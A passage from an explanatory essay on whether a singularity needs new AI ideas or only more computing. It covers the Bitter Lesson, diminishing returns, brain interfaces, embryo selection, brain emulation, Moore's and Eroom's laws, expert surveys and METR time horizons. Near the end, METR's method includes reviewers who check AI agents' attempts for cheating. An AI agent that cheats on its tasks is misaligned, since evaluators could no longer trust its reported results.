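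Memory is further behind. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. According to Nvidia, a Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, about 1/350 of Moravec's figure, and a full rack of 72 chips has about a fifth of it.

All these figures are for running a mind that already exists, and creating one by training takes far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needed about a billion times more computing to train than to classify one picture. Moravec foresaw this difference and imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn from large collections of examples and then copy the results into every robot.

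Today's data centres go well beyond this. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt installation of 40,000 Rubin chips that could do as much 16-bit arithmetic in under two hours. If AI companies still can't produce a system that learns like a person, either the brain estimates are much too low or current training methods use computing far less efficiently than the brain does. Sutskever's missing principle would explain the inefficiency. Those who think computing power is enough can answer that a person also starts with what evolution has built in, and that an inefficient method may still work if computing becomes cheap enough.

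### The Bitter Lesson

Moravec noticed that learning replaced hand-written rules as computers improved. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. He also attributed AI's decades of slow progress largely to researchers' weak computers.

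The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, turned this pattern into a general rule. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more and more computing had beaten methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He gave four main examples:

- **Chess.** Most researchers in computer chess had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The machine that beat Kasparov relied on a massive search through possible moves.
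- **Go.** Researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. Programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded about twenty years after the chess victory.
- **Speech.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computing beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later went further in the same direction.
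- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges and simple shapes that their designers had chosen. Modern neural networks learn what to look for, with very little built in.

Sutton explained why researchers keep making the same mistake. Available computing power hardly changes during a typical project, so building in knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. If that knowledge helps as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, and computing power doubles every two years, a general method will catch up in less than seven years. By then, the built-in knowledge may make the older system harder to enlarge. The researcher has published a real improvement that does little for the field in the long run.

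This history poses a problem for Allen and Greaves, who wanted a science of cognition to come first. Sutton thought that the contents of minds were hopelessly complex and that researchers should build only methods that can discover those contents, instead of trying to put them into programs themselves.

The claim that no new ideas are needed is harder to support. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) note in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that Go programs improved significantly in 2006 because of a new algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined this kind of search with neural networks and used roughly 7,500 times as much computing as Deep Blue. The computing was essential, but people also had to invent methods that could use it. Sutton also said that speech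 recognition needed plentiful computing but advanced only once "a means was found to put it to good use".

The Bitter Lesson is mainly about which ideas last. It gives researchers a reason to expect that any missing idea will be a general way of learning or searching rather than a theory of common sense. It could even count against relying on today's language models. Sutton wanted systems that can make discoveries as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing starts with many of those existing discoveries.

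### Quiggin's objection

Even if more computing always helps, it may help less and less. The economist John Quiggin (John Q on the blog Crooked Timber) argued this in *Singularity review repost* (2012), a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. Some parts of a problem may get harder gradually and others exponentially. Progress can be fast while people solve the easier parts, but he argued that it will then be linear at best, even if the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially.

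Suppose each further step of difficulty doubles the computation required, and hardware doubles in power every two years. After 20 years, computers are 1,024 times as powerful but have advanced only ten steps. After 40 years, they are about a million times as powerful and have advanced twenty steps. The second 20 years added far more computing power than the first but produced the same ten-step advance.

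Quiggin's example was weather forecasting, where Thompson and colleagues later found that exponential growth in computing power accompanied roughly linear improvement. They found the same pattern in chess, Go, protein folding and oil exploration. Ten times more computing power reduced the error in American three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. If computing power doubles every two years, an improvement of one degree would take about 20 years. Improvement takes so much computing partly because forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks in all three dimensions makes eight times as many.

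Linear progress can still add up to large gains. In chess, Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing went with a gain of about 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Repeated gains of this kind took programs from novice level in 1957 to well beyond the human champion. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. A player who is 242 Elo points stronger can expect to take about 80 per cent of the points in a match, so each equal step on the scale brings a decisive advantage. Quiggin's objection therefore doesn't rule out reaching AGI by adding computing. It is a bigger problem for an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement has to make the next one come sooner.

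The main reply is that better methods can change how much computing power each step requires. They can do this in several ways, with different results. The table shows how many steps are completed in each case, under the same assumptions about hardware and difficulty as before.

| | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware improves, method stays the same | 10 | 20 |
| One new method cuts the computation needed about a thousandfold | 20 | 30 |
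| New methods halve the computation needed every two years | 20 | 40 |

A single thousandfold saving in computing power equals 20 years of hardware progress, but progress then returns to its old pace. A steady supply of smaller improvements doubles the pace for as long as it lasts.

A new method can also make each further step require less computing. A chess program that considers ten possible moves at every turn has to examine a million positions to look six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. If a better program could safely ignore all but three of the ten, it could look about twelve moves ahead with the same number of positions. Each later increase in computing would also add about twice as many moves as it would for the first program.

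This answers Quiggin, but it is no longer an argument that computing power is enough, since somebody has to find the better methods. A forecaster can add those methods to the hardware trend if they arrive steadily, but the critics' objection still applies if the next one has to be a breakthrough.

Chess provides evidence that both computing power and better methods matter. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing explained 88 per cent of the variation in the programs' strength. But that figure includes some of the effect of better methods, because newer programs usually had both better methods and more computing, and the comparison measured only computing. The same paper cites a study in which a modern chess algorithm running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing. However,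 chess programmers now refine their programs by having them play enormous numbers of test games, so fast computers helped to produce the methods that a slow computer could have used.

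## Routes to a singularity that do not begin with AI

Vinge listed four ways technology might create greater-than-human intelligence, and only one was a computer that thinks for itself. The others were large computer networks combined with their users, interfaces that join a person and a computer so closely that they act as one mind, and biological improvements to human intelligence. If any of these three could start a singularity, a singularity doesn't require AI.

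Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", a term that other writers extend to biology. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because it starts with people, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest development problems. AI researchers would have to figure out what people really are and then build machines with all the same qualities.

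The comparison with AI has become less favourable to amplification since 1993. AI companies did not have to figure out what people are, because training produced much of the software for them. Amplification also starts from a finished brain, which is much harder to experiment on than a neural network. Engineers can alter a network, retrain it and compare a hundred versions, but altering a brain requires surgery, a willing patient and years of follow-up, or else a new generation of children.

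### Networks of people and computers

Vinge thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. Of the amplification projects he listed, he believed the internet was advancing fastest and that people vastly underestimated it. It has since grown from connecting millions of people to connecting billions.

Economic data show little sign of runaway growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pointed out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology affected the figures much. Those figures cover only the web's first decade, and output is a poor measure of free services such as search engines. Still, a network that had become superhumanly intelligent should have had some visible effect on growth by now.

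Vinge also suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, to encourage research on combining the two. In such tournaments, the teams beat computers playing alone for some years, but as the programs improved, the human partners had less to add. The same could happen in other kinds of work. People strengthen a network only while they can do something that its computers can't, so if AI keeps improving, a network that "wakes up" will be hard to distinguish from an AI that does. Nobody has identified the breakthrough this route needs, because waking up hasn't been defined.

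### Brain–computer interfaces

Vinge thought a direct link between brain and computer would be very useful to stroke victims even at 100 bits per second. He wrote that plugging into the optic nerve might provide about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes an implant that reads brain activity through thin wires in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In October 2026 the company said that a participant had controlled a cursor by thought at 11.32 bits per second, as Antipov reported in *Рекорд мозга* (2026). That is about the same as picking the correct target out of 2,500 every second. The rate is about a ninth of Vinge's lower figure and one 88,000th of his higher one. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 33 years to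 reach the higher figure, a million bits per second.

Implants can also restore speech. A team at the University of California, Davis, gave one to a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the man used it independently every day for two years and was able to work full time.

These are large gains for people who have lost the ability to move or speak, but they restore abilities that most people have. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink says its cursor is now faster than one a healthy person controls by hand. But moving a cursor faster doesn't give someone better ideas. A singularity would need a link that adds memory or reasoning, and data rates don't measure that. Vinge thought that adding to the brain's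 existing pathways would be vastly harder than plugging into one of them. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

Another obstacle is physical, because every thread that surgeons push into the cortex displaces tissue. A patent that Neuralink received on 17 November describes a way around this. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, and these would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals to them. A patent doesn't show that the method works, but if it does, it would be a breakthrough in the strict sense, because more wires and faster chips would not have produced it.

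Brain-computer interfaces also already depend on AI. Neuralink trained an AI system on 50,000 hours of brain signals, and Jin reports that this made calibrating the device several times faster.

### Selecting embryos for intelligence

The most developed proposal for raising human intelligence biologically is embryo selection. A couple having in vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos. A clinic can read each embryo's DNA, add up the small effects of many genetic differences to predict which child would score highest on an intelligence test, and implant that embryo.

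A short calculation gives the expected gain in IQ points:

gain = *i* × 15 × √(*r*² / 2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic test can predict. The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents have only about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people. *i* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group typically exceeds the group's average, about 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred.

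| Share of IQ variation the test predicts | Gain, best of 10 embryos | Gain, best of 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 4 points | 6 points |
| 20 per cent | 7 points | 12 points |
| 50 per cent | 12 points | 19 points |

The last row assumes that genes account for half of the variation in IQ and that the test measures their effects perfectly. Existing tests are nearer the top of the table. Most couples also have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and the best one may not lead to a birth, so real gains would be smaller.

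A gain of 12 IQ points would not produce anybody outside the existing human range, but if every child in a generation gained that much, about ten times as many would score above 145. This might speed up research considerably. Faster research is closer to what von Neumann had in mind than to Vinge's superhumanity.

The delay is a bigger problem. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would start work as a researcher around 2050, after the period in which Sutskever expects AI to learn as well as a person. Five rounds of selection at 12 points each would add 60 points, but at 25 years per generation they would take 125 years. Cheaper gene sequencing would not shorten a generation. Scientists could avoid most of the wait by breeding several generations in the laboratory, but they would need a reliable way to turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, which would be a breakthrough in reproductive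 biology. Without it, embryo selection is the route that depends least on AI or new ideas, but it is too slow and too weak to start a runaway.

### How whole brain emulation would work

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain into software that behaves as the brain does. It doesn't fit neatly into Vinge's list, because the result is a thinking computer that nobody has had to design. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a detailed roadmap after a workshop in Oxford. The process has three steps:

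1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to show details of about 5 nanometres within each slice, with a depth of 50 nanometres.
2. **Translate.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds its connections (synapses), identifies what kind of cell it is, and estimates how strongly it affects its neighbours. The result is a database of the brain's parts and how they connect.
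3. **Simulate.** A computer calculates from moment to moment how every part responds to the signals it receives. The emulation also needs a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings.

Emulation is feasible only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation", a level below which the finer details can be ignored. To emulate an old computer, for example, a programmer keeps track of its bits and ignores the exact electric currents, because small differences in current don't change the bits. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small swirls affect large ones. Most participants at the workshop placed the brain's level somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

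The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brains. The largest, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), are a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons and a similar volume of human cortex. The human piece is 0.00007 per cent of a human brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

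Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation is easier to forecast than AI because researchers can measure how far they still have to go. The first complete map, of a worm with 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. Over the next 40 years, complete maps grew to 166,000 neurons, doubling in size about every four and a half years. At that pace, a complete human map would take a little over 80 more years.

The cost of mapping neurons has also fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about 16,500 dollars for the worm and about 100 dollars in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At 100 dollars per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars. A chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron approaching 1 dollar by 2030, which would reduce the cost of a human map to about 86 billion dollars.

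Most of the saving in brain mapping has come from AI. In an early project, people took more than 11 hours on average to trace a fly neuron. Automated tracing later reduced the human work to 19 minutes of checking per neuron, but at that rate, checking a whole human brain would take one person about 14 million years of full-time work. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on AI tools that make far fewer mistakes. The latest tools have already cut important error rates at least tenfold.

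Computing power is less of an obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory. The 40,000-chip Rubin installation that Nvidia describes has enough of both on paper, but moving data between the chips fast enough would be difficult. The estimated speed is about 10,000 times Carlsmith's figure for matching the brain's abilities with the right software. That ratio is roughly how much more computing power it takes to copy a brain without knowing which of its details could be left out.

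### Whether a copy needs a theory of the mind

Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone could duplicate a brain without knowing how its parts work together. Hanson had answered a similar objection in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he compared brain emulation to moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who understands the language the program is written in can do this without understanding the program itself. Similarly, scientists would need good models of brain cells and synapses, but no theory of how billions of them produce thought. Cannon gave Allen the same reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He also expected scanners to capture activity as well as structure, because they were improving exponentially.

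A biologist objects that current methods don't capture enough detail about the brain for the models to work with. According to *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), the chemicals that preserve a cell's structure destroy information about its thousands of proteins and its concentrations of ions, which determine how a synapse behaves. A living brain also keeps changing while scientists record it.

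The fruit fly provides the best test so far. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of more than 127,000 neurons, built by a team led by Philip Shiu. The team took the connections from a brain map, added predictions of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and gave every neuron the same simple rule for firing. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, for instance about which neurons make a fly extend its feeding tube.

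This is surprisingly good for a model that leaves out nearly everything the biologist complained about, and it supports Hanson's view that much of the detail may not matter. However, the tests mostly covered feeding and grooming, two circuits that scientists already understood well, and the researchers had used known facts about feeding to set the model's one adjustable number. Reproducing a fly's reaction to sugar is also much less than reproducing its ability to learn.

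In 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which then produced several behaviours. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* attributes these behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits. Critics quoted in Improve the News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer* replied that the model lacked important motor neurons, had no memory and could not learn. Others pointed out that the simulated brain supplied little more than steering, while separate software moved the legs.

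The worm is better evidence for the sceptics. Scientists have had a map of its wiring for 40 years and have since mapped about ten worms completely, yet simulations reproduce only basic behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues say that working out a neuron's function from its structure is "an unsolved challenge". Recording the function directly is also difficult. Even in mice, researchers can follow only about a million neurons at once, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and physical limits may prevent them from recording every neuron in a large brain.

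They plan to measure structure and activity together in the same small animals, learn how the two are related, and apply the relationship to larger brains. Google's researchers have already released a preliminary dataset of this kind for a zebrafish larva. Emulation needs money and engineering but no new idea if a neural network can learn the relationship from enough such data, but it needs a breakthrough in scanning if some essential property leaves no trace in preserved tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom took a middle position that seems right on the present evidence. They held that emulation requires a good understanding of many small processes, and some understanding of larger ones to test the results, but far less than a full theory of the mind.

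### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson was mainly interested in what would happen after the first success. Raising and educating a skilled worker takes more than twenty years, but copying an emulation takes only hardware. Hanson imagined a contract lawyer willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. She keeps doing so until lawyers' wages fall close to the lowest she would accept, and by then a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of her.

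In the 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he argued that the whole economy would grow much faster, for three reasons:

1. Factories could produce workers as quickly as employers needed them, which could by itself double or quadruple growth.
2. The price of computing falls much faster than the economy grows. Once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker falls just as fast.
3. Faster growth pays for more computers and more research on them, so computers improve faster too.

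Hanson based the size of his forecast on past jumps in growth. World output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up about 250-fold with the start of farming and 60-fold with the start of industry. Hanson concluded that after a similar change, output would double in between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, but either result would be far faster than any growth on record. Two past transitions are a weak basis for estimating the new doubling time, but the reasons for expecting faster growth don't depend on that estimate.

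None of this requires a mind more intelligent than a person. A very fast emulation would have only what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity", so Hanson's boom might not count as a singularity by Vinge's definition, but it could quickly lead to one. A thousand copies of a great chip designer, each running a hundred times faster than a human brain, would do 100,000 years of design work in a year.

Emulation is therefore the strongest case against the claim that a singularity requires AI, provided that an emulated person doesn't count as AI. Researchers could emulate a brain without discovering how to design a mind, which the critics say AI requires. But emulation is unlikely to come first. The website for Hanson's book *The Age of Em* suggests that cheap emulations will arrive "within perhaps a century", and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem.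 AI that could read a whole human brain from scans would also be extremely useful for AI research, so it might start an intelligence explosion before anyone finished the first emulation. Hanson's three reasons would apply equally to any AI that could do most human jobs.

### Molecular manufacturing

Some futurists expected a singularity from molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build almost anything by putting individual molecules in place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that this technology would not be enough by itself. He thought progress would be very fast by present standards, but people would still have to design everything the machines made. Designing complex machines or medical instruments would take so much work that molecular manufacturing would not produce most goods for several years.

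Hanson reached a similar conclusion from economic figures. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he put at less than 10 per cent of American output. Human labour accounts for most income in rich countries, so a technology that replaces labour can change growth far more than one that makes factories cheaper.

Bostrom expected molecular manufacturing to lead to superintelligence fairly soon, because it would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. He guessed that neural networks or artificial evolution would then supply the software within a few years, and that emulation might if they didn't. If both approaches failed, he thought the singularity would have to wait until somebody made one of them work.

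## How AI's pace compares with computer hardware and biology

Critics who think AGI needs a breakthrough often contrast AI with computer hardware and biology, which seem to have moved much faster. Part of the difference comes from how people measure progress. For hardware and gene sequencing, they track the price of a fixed job, such as doing a billion calculations or sequencing one human genome. For AI, they usually compare what the best systems can do, at any price, with what a person can do.

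Whether progress seems slow can depend on how it is measured. Computer hardware would seem slow too if it were judged by the weather forecasts that Thompson and colleagues studied, which improved only linearly. Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress which is slowing on one measure is always speeding up on some other. For example, hardly anybody will notice if translation software goes from 30 to 31 per cent of sentences correct, but the same one-point gain from 98 to 99 per cent halves its errors.

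In an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis argued that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. A one-point increase may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none, so we can't use these scores to measure how fast AI is progressing.

To make the comparison fairer, we can measure AI as engineers measure hardware, by how much computing each new method needs to do a fixed job. Or we can judge hardware and biology as people judge AI, by results.

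### Moore's law and what it cost

Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years, and this version of Moore's law has held up remarkably well. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell chip had 208 billion in 2024, about 90 million times as many. That is a little over 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. (Blackwell gets some help from being two pieces of silicon joined together.)

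Price-performance matters more for AI, and its growth has slowed. Kurzweil thought in 2001 that the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling about every year. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI later examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about two and a half years. That is still exponential growth, but it produces a 16-fold improvement over a decade instead of a thousandfold one.

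Even the steady part of the trend took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at about the same rate, so each researcher must have been contributing less. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. At today's productivity, as many researchers as there were in the early 1970s would need about 36 years to double chip density.

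This looks a lot like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, but in the field that critics cite as an example of easy progress. The chip industry kept to its schedule by hiring enough researchers to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry they examined, so a smooth trend may reflect growing spending on researchers rather than ideas that come easily.

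### Cheaper sequencing and more expensive drugs

The cost of gene sequencing has fallen even faster. The US National Human Genome Research Institute reports that its sequencing centres spent about 95 million dollars to read one human genome in September 2001 and 525 dollars in May 2022, so the cost halved every 14 months on average.

But the cost fell unevenly. It halved about every 20 months until October 2007, when it was about 7.1 million dollars. Over the next four years it halved every five months, reaching 7,700 dollars, and after that it halved only about every 33 months. The institute attributes the sudden drop to new machines that read millions of short DNA fragments at once. Extending the old trend in 2007 would have given a predicted cost of about 1.3 million dollars for October 2011, about 170 times too high. The fastest of these trends therefore owes much of its speed to a new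 method that could not have been predicted from the trend itself.

Reading genomes is a tool, and people want biology mainly for its results, such as new medicines. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Jack Scannell and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs American regulators approved for every billion dollars companies spent on research and development, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. The paper called this trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

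The tools improved enormously over the same period. By Scannell and colleagues' account, a chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year as one in the early 1980s, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. They suggested several reasons why this didn't help more:

- A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are good and now cheap.
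- Regulators demand more evidence of safety than they used to.
- Companies with large profits added staff and projects without much regard for efficiency.
- Researchers relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which may be a poor guide to what will help a patient.

The decline stopped around 2010, according to a 2020 follow-up by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others, but approvals per dollar remained far below their 1950s level.

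Comparing sequencing costs with the abilities of AI systems therefore means comparing biology's tools with AI's results. AI's main tool is the computer, which improved as fast as almost anything in history. Biology's results have improved too, since patients have many more good drugs than they did in 1950, but each new drug cost more to find than the last. It is hard to argue that AI progressed more slowly than biology in results per dollar.

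### Hanson's poll of AI experts

Nobody has a price curve for progress towards human-level AI, so Hanson asked people who might know. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes returning in 2012 to a conference on probability in AI, 21 years after presenting a paper in the field. He guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, and that progress had not noticeably sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

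Over the next five years, he asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question. He asked them to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they wouldn't pick out only what had since gone well. Melanie Mitchell said 5 per cent for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10 per cent for representing knowledge. Claire Cardie gave the language field 20 per cent. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had come less than 1 per cent of the way. The exception was constraint satisfaction, finding a solution that meets a list of conditions, such as a timetable. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that computers had reached human level there twenty years before.

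Hanson's forecast assumed that AI would keep progressing at the same pace. A field that covers 5 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years would need another 380 years to cover the rest, and one that covers 10 per cent would need another 180. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson's survey is the best direct evidence that AI progress was slow, but it isn't very good. He asked experts he happened to meet, about 15 of them according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. The extrapolation also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level, but a few subfields might be enough, or some necessary ones might not exist yet.

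A bigger problem is that "5 per cent of the way" has no unit. Suppose an ability depends on something that has to double twenty times at a steady rate. After ten doublings, half the time has passed, but researchers have only about a thousandth of what they need. An expert who measured progress by the total would say the field had barely started.

The experts' comments about acceleration are more useful than their percentages. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) summarises the answers as showing acceleration in only one subfield, but the table on the same page lists four. Three of these reports came in 2015 and 2016. David Kelley had seen acceleration in big data analysis only in the previous two or three years. Kautz had seen it in language, and Jeff Legault in robotics, in the previous five. All three periods began close to 2012, when AlexNet appeared.

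Kautz said in 2016 that language had come 10 per cent of the way to human level in twenty years, which implies another 180 years at a constant pace. Ten years later, language models translate, summarise documents and hold long conversations on almost any subject. That is clearly much more than the 5 per cent of progress that the old rate would have produced, though people may disagree about whether it is human level. Hanson's experts were probably right about the twenty years they had seen, but the extrapolation failed because the pace changed.

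### How fast algorithms improved

Grace took the other approach and looked for areas where researchers had measured progress on well-defined problems. Her study, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers six:

- **Boolean satisfiability.** These programs look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula come out true. They improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year in recent competitions.
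- **Games.** Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year over three. Better hardware accounted for roughly half of each.
- **Factoring.** The largest number that anyone had split into its prime factors grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Computing power grew ten-thousand-fold over that time, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from it.
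- **Physics simulations.** About half of the improvement came from hardware.
- **Operations research.** Some programs for planning and scheduling problems roughly doubled in speed every year, but others improved less consistently.
- **Machine learning.** Gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply in recent decades, although some vision tasks had lately sped up.

Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. If hardware doubles in power every two years, this is equivalent to algorithms doubling in efficiency every two to four years, a somewhat slower rate but in the same range. Lanier's claim that programmers had little to show for decades of work doesn't fit these cases. Most of the improvements were small, and together they produced fairly smooth progress from year to year.

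People tend to notice and report problems on which there has been a lot of progress. Grace therefore put more trust in competitions, where the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. The best example is the satisfiability contests, which supplied 190,074 results on 3,015 problems from 2007, 2009 and 2011. Every program in a contest ran on the same hardware, so faster computers can't explain the differences between the programs. Progress in these contests was among the slowest in the study, at 5 to 15 per cent a year, a rate at which performance takes between 5 and 14 years to double.

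*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) raises the same worry about linear solvers, optimisation programs that people had often cited as evidence of fast progress in algorithms generally. Around half of the 113 algorithm families it covers had improved little or not at all. But for problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent had improved at least as much as hardware.

Much of this is general computer science rather than AI. Factoring a large number doesn't require intelligence in the sense that matters here, and all these problems have a score that researchers can try to improve. Grace expected easily measured abilities to improve faster than vaguer ones, such as how well speech recognition works across all the situations where people might want it. Her estimate of 50 to 100 per cent is therefore probably too high for AI before 2013. Methods for training language models have improved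 faster since then.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, has since produced a measure of ability with a unit that anyone can understand. It introduced the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The idea is to measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person, and then to find the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

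1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. It averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for running programs, attempts each task six times. A computer scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs, and reads off the point where it crosses 50 per cent.

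The curve has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With *h* at two hours and *b* at 1, the system would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained, and the people METR times come to them without background knowledge. A two-hour horizon is therefore more comparable to a new hire's first two hours, and doesn't mean that the AI can do any two hours of an employee's work.

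The horizon has grown very quickly:

| Published | Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

By early 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a statistical range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a new set of tasks that includes much harder ones. It reports horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and a current doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months from 2019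 to early 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a rougher description from The Information, that recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

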